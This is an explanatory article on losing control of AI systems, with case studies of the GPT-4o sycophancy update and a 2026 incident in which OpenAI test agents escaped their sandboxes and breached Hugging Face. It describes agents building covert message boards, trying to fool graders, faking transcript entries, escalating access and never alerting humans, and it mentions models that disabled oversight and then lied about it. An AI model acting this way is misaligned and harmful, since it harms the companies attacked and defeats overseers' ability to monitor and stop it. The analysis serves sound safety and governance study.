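# Losing control of AI: when creators will not use their control and when they no longer can

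## Two ways to lose control, and how to tell them apart

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is acting against their wishes. The term covers cases ranging from a chatbot that misbehaves for a weekend to an imagined future system that nobody can ever switch off. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific survey backed by some thirty governments, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour when it acts in unwanted ways.

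The creator of a system, meaning whoever builds it and could change or stop it, can lose control of it in two ways. The first is unwillingness, where a company has the means to understand and correct its system but doesn't use them, because a rival is close behind, the correction costs money, or checking is a nuisance. The second is exhausted capacity, where the company tries as hard as it can but its understanding of the system, or its tools for changing it, fall short. The distinction affects what to do next, because a company that will not pay for testing needs a reason to pay, while one that pays and still cannot tell what its model is doing needs better science or should not be running the model.

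Both ideas are older than today's AI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), described something close to exhausted capacity in a 1960 essay, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener granted that people may always come to understand their machines eventually, but a machine can act so much faster than its operators think that they criticize its actions only after the damage is done, much as a driver may react to a wall only after the car has hit it. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, described something closer to unwillingness in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Winner asked why people so often speak of technology as a force with a life of its own, and answered partly that people had stopped steering it. One of his models is Mary Shelley's Victor Frankenstein, who makes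 a living creature and then runs away from it.

### Control as a loop

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing on the subject describes the loss of control without first describing control. By their definition, someone is in control if they can set goals with a fair chance of success and then reach them reliably. Outcomes that come from luck, such as winning a lottery, do not count, and neither do outcomes that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise. Reaching a goal reliably takes a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which has to keep running because the world keeps changing.

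Here the loop has four parts: a goal, information about the system, a decision, and a correction that takes effect in time. For a company that runs a chatbot, the goal is a description of how the model should behave. Information comes from tests, logs and complaints, and its quality depends on comprehension, meaning the creator's ability to find out and understand what the system does and why. The company then decides whether to launch the model, hold it back or step in. It can correct the model by rewording its standing instructions, retraining it, restricting it or shutting it down.

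Safety engineers have analysed accidents in these terms for decades. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies one of the engineers' methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to AI. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The analyst names the losses to avoid, draws the control structure, and lists the ways a control action could go wrong: nobody takes it, somebody takes it needlessly, it comes at the wrong moment, or it lasts for the wrong length of time. The analyst then looks for the causes of these failures. The paper does this for a simple loop, in which people operate a system with an AI inside it, and lists the causes that AI makes more likely.

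In some of these scenarios, the human controllers could still correct the AI but are unwilling to. In one, they recognise that they ought to restrict it or take it offline, but don't because they have come to depend on it. They may need it for revenue or to keep a service running. Pride can also play a part, since managers who have staked their reputation on a project are slow to admit that it needs shutting down. In another scenario, the controllers put safeguards in place but drop them too early because they take a run without accidents as proof that the safeguards were unnecessary. In these cases the loop fails at the decision, or earlier, at the goal, when the controllers have put growth or speed ahead of safety.

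Exhausted capacity can break the loop in other places:

- Information. The controllers' picture of the AI may be wrong in ways that their tests do not reveal. A model may behave well under examination and differently afterwards, or conceal an ability that it has.
- Decision. The AI may work so much faster than its controllers that they cannot react to what it does and have to predict it, which people do badly with a complex system. This is Wiener's wall again.
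- Correction. A command may have no effect. Barrett and colleagues imagine an AI that interferes with the mechanism for checking who is giving orders, and so treats its real controller as an impostor.

Knowing where control broke down does not always show which kind of failure occurred. When a company lacks information about its system, the reason may be that no test exists to produce it, or that the company never ran the test. Barrett and colleagues describe a hypothetical system threatened by both kinds of failure. An intelligence agency uses an AI agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools) to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. The agency may keep relying on the agent despite its errors. Or an operator may add a single keyword to the watch list and disrupt the agent's judgement in general, which is hard to foresee because the agent's inner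 workings are opaque. In both cases a plot goes unflagged, and the two failures look the same from outside.

### The test: C, B and R

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and this distinction separates the two ways to lose control. In their example, a room stays cold either because its heater is too weak for a blizzard or because the owner has capped a powerful heater to save fuel. Similarly, the creator of an AI system may be unable to control it or may choose not to. The test applied to every case from here on uses three quantities to tell which. It is only a device for sorting cases and comes from none of the works cited.

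- C is the cost of keeping control, or of regaining it.
- B is what the creator chooses to pay.
- R is the most that the creator could pay.

Let C be what the creator must give up to keep control, including money, researchers' time, months of delay and customers' goodwill. B is how much the creator is willing to give up, and R is the most it could give up. If B ≥ C, the creator keeps control. If B < C ≤ R, the creator could keep control but won't give up enough to do so, which is unwillingness. If C > R, the creator can't give up enough, which is exhausted capacity. For example, suppose a heater can produce at most 10 kilowatts and its owner has capped it at 6. If the room needs 8 kilowatts, the owner could warm it by raising the cap but chooses not to. If the room needs 12 during a blizzard, even removing the cap would not be enough.

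C is the sacrifice required by the least demanding measure that would have worked, which need not be a repair of the part that failed. For example, the space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in 1986, when a rubber seal failed in the cold. Chin and colleagues find it useful to read the disaster both as a shortage of capacity, since the seal could not cope with the temperature, and as a clash of goals, since NASA, the US space agency, was under political pressure to launch often. The test supports the second reading. Nobody could have redesigned the seal that morning, but NASA could have waited for a warmer day. It chose to launch even though engineers had warned about low temperatures and waiting would have meant only a delay.

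Sometimes nobody could control a system, whatever they were willing to give up. Barrett and colleagues accept that this may be true of AI far more capable than people. They think analyzing the control loop could still be useful then, because it might show designers that they should not build the system.

That suggestion reveals a weakness in the test, because the result depends on when the test is applied, so any judgment has to state its date. Before a system exists, its creator can keep control by not building it, which is painful for most creators but possible. At that point, nearly every loss of control counts as unwillingness. A year after launch, the creator in the same case may no longer be able to keep control, especially if the system becomes harder to correct as people come to rely on it.

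The quantities are also hard to measure, since no company publishes its R, so one usually has to infer them. One can infer B from what the creator did. If the creator later regained control, then C was within its reach, at least by that time. If it used everything it had and failed, C was above R. Verdicts are most doubtful when the creator never seriously tried, because then there is no evidence of what trying would have required.

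### A worked example: GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. After seeing how the new version behaved, it changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

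The fault came from training. A model like this learns partly from reward signals, which are scores that make highly rated kinds of answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change looked like an improvement when the company tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

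Of the four parts of the loop, the goal was sound, since OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery. The information was patchy. Routine tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but flattery wins approval, so this measure improved as the fault got worse. The launch process had no test for flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while and the company was researching related problems. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh their unease against the users' approval, and it decided to launch. A week later the company wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call." Once OpenAI made the correction, it worked.

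Before the launch, then, C was what OpenAI would have lost by holding back one update while someone looked into the testers' doubts. The company could certainly have accepted that loss, and after the rollback it set about adding a test for flattery to its process. This was unwillingness, and it lasted only days, since OpenAI fully rolled back the update as soon as the problem was plain. There is some support for reading it as inability instead, because OpenAI also wrote that its tests will never catch everything, and nobody seems to have predicted what several harmless-looking changes would do together. But the testers had noticed that something was wrong, which was reason enough to delay the launch even if nobody understood the cause.

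What happened to GPT-4o afterwards shows more clearly what C can consist of. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, around the release of its successor GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after users, some of whom had grown attached to it, pushed back hard. OpenAI (2026) explains that some subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work elsewhere and liked the older model's manner. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still picked it on a given day. Business and education customers kept it inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page (2026).

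OpenAI did not lose control of GPT-4o in August. It had long since removed the April update, and it attributed the model's final retirement to low usage, without mentioning danger. (The Decoder describes GPT-4o in general as a people-pleaser, and a critic who thinks the ordinary version also did harm would say the August reversal showed unwillingness to use control.) The episode shows that correcting a model can become harder even when the means of correction work. OpenAI could still withdraw GPT-4o, but doing so angered customers and perhaps lost it subscriptions. This is the kind of dependency Barrett and colleagues describe. By February few people were left to object, and withdrawing the model had become easier.

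### When nobody looked, and who could have acted

Calling the GPT-4o launch a case of unwillingness stretches the word, because OpenAI overlooked testing for flattery rather than refusing to do it. Here and in later cases, inattention counts as unwillingness if the creator could have corrected it with more effort, because much the same measures help against neglect and refusal: a duty to test, a penalty for not testing, and a person with the authority to delay a launch.

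One can dispute this, because someone who has never thought of a danger has not refused to make the sacrifices needed to avoid it, and may need information more than pressure. Barrett and colleagues put controllers who misunderstand the AI, for whatever reason, in a different category from controllers who will not act.

A bigger worry is hindsight. After an accident, the one test that would have caught the problem looks easy, because nobody counts the hundreds of other tests that would have found nothing. To be fair to the creator, C has to include the effort of searching for the right test, given what people knew at the time. A sensible rule is to speak of inattention only where somebody had a cue to follow up. The GPT-4o case clearly meets that standard, since the testers had said they were uneasy and the company already knew of the risk.

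Warning signs also get easier to miss. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describe organisations that grow complacent because nothing has gone wrong yet, until some event hits several neglected weaknesses at once. They recommend regular audits, which would let managers see a slow decline.

Another difficulty is that C and R always belong to somebody. Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to who holds it and at what level. A delivery firm that loses one truck may still deliver its parcels on time, whatever has happened to the driver. At OpenAI, the testers could raise doubts about the update, but the company decided whether to launch it. OpenAI as a company could therefore have stopped the launch, though any one tester probably could not.

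The gap is wider between companies. Suppose a safety measure takes a year, and a firm that stopped for a year would lose its customers to rivals and go under. For that firm, C is greater than R. If all the firms stop together, none falls behind, and each bears only a year's delay. The industry may well be able to bear that, and a state may be able to order it. The same loss of control would then count as exhausted capacity for the company and as unwillingness for the industry or the state.

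This makes it tempting to pick the actor that gives the answer one wants. A company can present itself as one competitor among many, unable to slow down. Its critics can talk about "the industry" or "humanity" as if these could make decisions the way a board of directors does. But reaching agreement takes effort, and that effort must be included in C for any group. Barrett and colleagues list some of the obstacles: governments differ in the risks they will accept, laboratories in a single country may fail to settle on shared standards, and the parties do not all have the same information. If agreeing takes more effort than the group can muster, the group's capacity is exhausted too.

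### Active and passive loss of control

Policy documents on AI use another pair of terms that is easily confused with this one. The *International AI Safety Report* separates active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, the AI behaves in ways that undermine control, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In the passive kind, people hand important decisions over to AI systems and stop exercising meaningful oversight, without the AI doing anything to undermine control. They may do so because they trust the systems or because competitors are delegating too.

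The active–passive division is about how the AI behaves, while the division between unwillingness and exhausted capacity is about what the creator could have done. Passive loss can involve either unwillingness or a lack of capacity, since the report describes it in terms of decisions too opaque, complex or fast "to allow for or incentivise meaningful oversight". If a system's speed does not allow for oversight, the overseers lack capacity. If nothing gives them an incentive to look, they may have the capacity but not the will. The two distinctions can combine in any way, as these invented cases show.

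| | Unwillingness (B < C ≤ R) | Exhausted capacity (C > R) |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive:** the AI does nothing to undermine control | A lender builds an AI system to decide on loans and skips reviews that it could afford, because its rivals skip them | The lender's system makes so many decisions, on grounds so opaque, that no review the lender could pay for would catch the errors in time |
| **Active:** the AI undermines control | Tests show that a model switches off its monitor; the developer could retrain it, but releases it to keep a launch date | A model behaves well in every test that its developer can devise, then evades monitoring and shutdown after release |

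Active loss can occur together with unwillingness, because an AI that resists control is not necessarily beyond control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second edition of the report, describe laboratory experiments in which models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done, which the researchers detected. A developer that saw such results and could fix the problem, but released the model anyway, would have chosen to lose control. This could plausibly happen, since Bengio and colleagues also note that those who deploy AI may come under pressure to cut back safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop. The GPT-4o update best fits passive loss and unwillingness because it did not resist its makers, but the fit is imperfect because no one had put it in charge of important decisions.

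Definitions of loss of control also differ on whether it can be undone. The 2025 edition of the report requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Bengio and colleagues changed this to regaining control being "either extremely costly or impossible", which covers both C ≤ R and C > R. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of definitions and proposed three degrees, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction.

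GPT-4o's weekend would be a deviation at most. The scale is a good guide to how much a case matters, but it doesn't identify the cause. Bounded loss in particular could be either kind of lost control, since the creator may or may not be able to bear a great cost.

Research so far has covered AI systems much more than their creators. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, including strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. The rating is based on models available up to mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. The review left out passive loss of control, and all eight properties it covered belong to the AI. Particular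 cases are needed to establish what a developer could have done about these properties and what it would have had to give up.

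## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, ten days after it began.

Two detailed accounts followed on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other is by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did and why. They did not check OpenAI's report, so what follows about decisions by OpenAI's staff relies on the company's own account.

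### What the agents did

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack to learn what safeguards they need before release. In one of its tests, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. Each agent works in a sandbox, a virtual computer that is supposed to have no connection to the internet or to other agents. For the test, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, since they would have hidden what the models could do. It left the agents one shared service, a software store called Artifactory, which could reach the internet and let them install what they needed.

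The trouble started during training, before any of these tests, when an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in Artifactory on 12 May asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May agents were relaying requests to the internet through Artifactory. In late June agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator powers over the store, and on 4 July their traffic crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

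Agents were back on the internet by the next day, and they soon made a new message board by creating folders and writing messages in the folder names. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by 13 July about 1,200 of them had joined the main board and sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

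Many of these agents had tasks with no solution. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without hacking. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They looked for a way to fool the scorer, and went to Hugging Face largely to find clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how flags were obtained, so an agent could have submitted its calculated flag and passed.

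On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online. The next day agents used these credentials, and flaws they had found in Hugging Face's systems, to extract secrets from its servers and then run commands on them. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They copied private data and code until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems and gained full control of a cluster of machines there on 19 July.

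Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part. Wijk and colleagues searched the records for agents that had considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

### When people could have stepped in

The first chance came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed agents reaching the internet where OpenAI had forbidden it. The team could have alerted security staff, who could have closed the route. OpenAI does not say which team it was or what it did next. It admits weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings, and says that odd behaviour by agents may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Staff may not have known who was responsible for dealing with a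 strange note in a software store.

On 27 June a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the network. Two weeks before the breach, they already understood much of what was happening and could have stopped the run, but the on-call staff advised that this wasn't necessary. OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Perhaps signs of hacking did not look alarming during a hacking test.

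The crash in early July led to the most serious response before the breach. Responders found an administrator account that no person had created. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, removed the password that all the agents shared, blocked the route they had used to gain administrator powers and told the software's maker about the flaw. It treated the problem as a security flaw to fix. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or what it meant that the agents were communicating, although responders had identified the board eight days earlier. The tests resumed after two days, although the company could have kept them paused until someone had explained why its agents kept breaking in.

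Between 8 and 11 July, nobody at OpenAI knew what was happening, as far as the two accounts reveal. The company had AI monitors that could have alerted it by reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) and flagging misconduct. These monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that they did not run on these tests. OpenAI says this was because it had concentrated on coding agents.

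The last chance to limit the damage came on 19 July, when a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. Before then, agents read 956 stored secrets and broke out of their software container onto the machine it ran on. OpenAI has since begun building a tool that can halt every test of a given kind at once, so the responders probably did not have one at the time.

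### Would an alarm have been enough?

OpenAI says its present monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". This claim appears in both the technical report and the shorter summary, but neither describes the trial behind it. Hindsight may also have helped, because OpenAI's researchers improved the monitors used in their investigation specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A monitor from early July might have done worse. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the claim, because the investigators' remit excluded safeguards.

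The claim is still believable because the agents discussed their plans openly and at great length. But a day's notice would have helped only if somebody had been ready to stop the tests, and it is less clear that anyone was. When staff received an alert on 27 June, they investigated it, understood much of what they found and let the run continue.

### The test before the breach

C depends on the least burdensome way OpenAI could have kept control. Patching Artifactory was not enough, because the agents kept finding flaws that nobody knew about. Stopping the June run might not have been enough either, since the July agents were a new batch. But OpenAI could have kept its hacking tests off after 5 July, or run them without Artifactory, until it knew the sandboxes could contain the agents.

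OpenAI could have borne a short delay in July, since it bore much longer ones in August. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym altogether and cut the research environment's access to Artifactory, then later removed Artifactory from the environment entirely. It went on to pause part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. So B < C ≤ R, and the loss of control before the breach was a case of unwillingness, which took the form of missed warnings.

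A defender of OpenAI could answer that large companies get alerts constantly and would get little done if they stopped work for each one. That is a fair reason to count false alarms as part of C. This argument might excuse the team in May, which may have seen only something odd. It is less convincing for 5 July, when responders knew that agents had taken over a shared service.

"Unwillingness" here describes the company, and perhaps no one in it. The team in May may have had no clear way to raise the matter, and the leaders in July had not heard about the board. OpenAI had the relevant facts and the power to act on them, but had not made sure that the same people had both.

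### What the investigators could and could not find out

After the breach, OpenAI managed to shut its agents down. It had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July, except for one overlooked version that it found and shut down four days later. OpenAI found it harder to work out what the agents had done and why.

The investigators eventually received about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. This was too much to read themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI. These analysis agents produced over a thousand pages, which contained errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

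GPT-5.6 Sol's analyses also often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was an attempt to deceive. Because GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them on purpose, though they caught no instance of this.

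Parts of the record were also false. Agents had learned to make a transcript display one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 of the transcripts contain faked entries. The faked entries the investigators found were small trials. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, unless the monitors use different records from the ones OpenAI handed over.

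OpenAI at first planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then extended this to six days over three visits. It set the period under study as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May and the later takeover of its own systems. The seven agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could redact anything not public, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They praise the company's openness and admit that a wish not to discourage such invitations in future influenced some of their drafting choices.

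Most of these limits were OpenAI's choice, for reasons that included trade secrets and an ongoing internal investigation. But Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has given METR an initial eight weeks and wide access to staff and transcripts to investigate similar incidents of its own, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. OpenAI also chose to lock away the research model, which was a sensible precaution but meant that nobody could run experiments on it. Nobody chose the unreliability of the analysis agents or the system resets that erased some records. The volume was partly a choice, because OpenAI decided to launch so many agents and let some run for days.

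The investigators kept learning more as OpenAI gave them more access. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied at most about 285 transcripts, which held roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack. For the third visit, it supplied a nearly complete set, and the investigators discovered the faked commands only then. There was still more to find out when their time ended. For the questions that OpenAI excluded, the test again points to unwillingness, since letting outsiders ask them would have taken time and caused the company some embarrassment.

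The events that remain unexplained make a better case that OpenAI had reached the limit of what it could do. Around 01:30 on 12 July many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack, and the investigators do not know why. With months to work they might have found out, but they would still have depended on AI readers they could not fully trust. It isn't clear that OpenAI could have bought better ones that summer, however much it spent. This conclusion is tentative because nobody has yet made the full effort. The lack of understanding also did not cause the breach, since staff could have stopped the June run without knowing the agents' goals.

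### An ordinary failure or a warning

Much of this looks like a familiar security lapse. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses warning signs that OpenAI saw but did not act on. But the setting was unusual, because OpenAI had turned off protections that customers' versions of the models have. In OpenAI's later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

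Incidents at Anthropic fit this reading even better. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had not needed to escape the test environment, because a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left it connected to the internet. The models had been told that it wasn't. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model pursues something its creators did not intend. That description is generous in one case, where a model continued its attack after recognising that its target was real.

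Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look, although the earliest dated from April. Its first search missed a fourth, from January, which was found in August while the company was gathering material for METR. Anthropic may have had no cue to look before July, so the charge of inattention is weaker against it than against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) and Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) report a similar incident involving Meta, in which one of its models hacked another company after a testing partner, which Fortune identifies as Irregular, mistakenly gave the model internet access.

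Others see the Hugging Face break-in as a sign of worse to come. One of the three investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. The evidence for this view is what the agents did once they had an opening. After losing their message board, they built another within days. They found new flaws after OpenAI had fixed the old ones. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run risky experiments for the group, which let the group learn things that no agent could have learned alone.

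The first reading correctly explains why OpenAI lost control in July. Ordinary measures available to the company would have prevented the break-in. The second reading, which also has good evidence behind it, concerns how well those measures will work against stronger agents. Monitoring becomes less reliable if agents can falsify the records, and a human response that takes five hours to begin is slow against agents that can spread through a company's servers in 13 hours. Both problems raise C. The protections on public products are only partly reassuring, because developers will continue to test their strongest models with some safeguards off.

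### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's remedies mostly address unwillingness, as the diagnosis would suggest, though a few address exhausted capacity.

| Remedy | What it might have changed | Explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors read the reasoning of capable models in all training and tests that involve tools | Staff would have learned of the July activity before the breach | Unwillingness: OpenAI had monitors but did not use them here |
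| After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish a false alarm within 30 minutes | The run on 27 June would probably have stopped | Unwillingness |
| Clearer rules on who must hear of a problem, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it | The leaders who dealt with the July crash might have known about the message board | Unwillingness, in the form of inattention |
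| Several independent barriers around each sandbox | A flaw in Artifactory alone would not have opened a way out | Mostly unwillingness, but also exhausted capacity, since the design allows for flaws nobody has found |
| Training that rewards models for stopping at impossible tasks and distrusting unauthorised instructions | Fewer agents would have joined the attack | Exhausted capacity, if the training works |
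| Automatic shutdown for severe problems, which OpenAI is still developing | Tests could have stopped within minutes on 19 July | Exhausted capacity, where people are too slow to react |

Some of OpenAI's training runs were still unmonitored when outside testing of its monitoring began, and the company says it has since changed this. The 30-minute rule may matter more than the monitors because it makes doubt a reason to stop, reversing the choice made on 27 June. It will work only if OpenAI keeps to it even when stopping is expensive and the last several alarms were false.

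In its plan, OpenAI does not promise outside investigators more time or a broader scope. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and submit the most serious to deeper investigation. This proposal would address the limits OpenAI chose to place on this investigation.

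## Slowing down alone or together: AI companies in a race

OpenAI could have kept its hacking tests off for a few weeks in July 2026 without losing much ground to its rivals. The choice is harder when the safety work would take a year. Suppose a company sees that its next system may be dangerous and knows roughly what work would make it safer. It expects its rivals to keep going in the meantime, so it does only part of the work and carries on. The rivals reason the same way, and sooner or later one of them builds a system that it cannot control.

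This section describes a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A company in this position may claim that it lacks the means to stop alone (C > R).

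### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

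A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still finishing first, so it has to work out how safe it can be before the follower finds it worthwhile to overtake. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower has two options:

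- Stay behind. The leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e).
- Overtake. To make up the gap, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI then succeeds with about that probability, so overtaking is worth almost s − Δ.

The follower stays behind if s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if its lead Δ is at least as large as the enmity e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

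With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind and almost 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it has nothing to gain. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, the follower would have overtaken, because it would have got 0.3 by staying behind and almost 0.4 by overtaking.

Now suppose both teams take full precautions. The leader still finishes first, and its AI is certain to succeed. The leader gets 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower gets 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the follower could get almost 0.8 by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.8 and winning the race. An agreement to take full precautions therefore needs some way to detect cheating.

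Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows every capability | 42% | 67% |

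More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners on safety. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

Surprisingly, ignorance is always the safest information state in the model, because a team that cannot tell how close the race is has less reason to take risks. Which of the other two states is worse depends on the enmity between teams and on how much capability matters.

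The model leaves out a great deal. In it, there is one race with one finish, all the teams feel the same enmity, and no government can step in. Customers never prefer the safer product, and safety work never improves a product. Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements such as uncertain information and a race that unfolds over time. Nobody has measured Δ or e for a real company, so the model can show the direction of each factor's effect but little about its size.

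The model also doesn't show that anyone is unable to stop. A team can always choose full safety and lose the race, though it would rather not. To show that a team can't stop, the model would need another assumption, such as companies going bankrupt if they fall behind.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic has changed its promise to stop more than once. In 2023, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing more dangerous models, committed it to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. That promise depended little on what rivals did. The third version, from early 2026, is weaker because it has Anthropic delay development as needed only until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a lead. The leader in the race model behaves in much the same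 way, taking as much care as its lead allows.

In June 2026 Anthropic said more openly that whether it paused would depend on its rivals. It wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It expected to slow or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. OpenAI argued instead that week that democratic governments should set the rules.

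Staff at several companies followed in July with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to set the pace of AI deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune (2026) describes the letter's language as careful and slightly vague.

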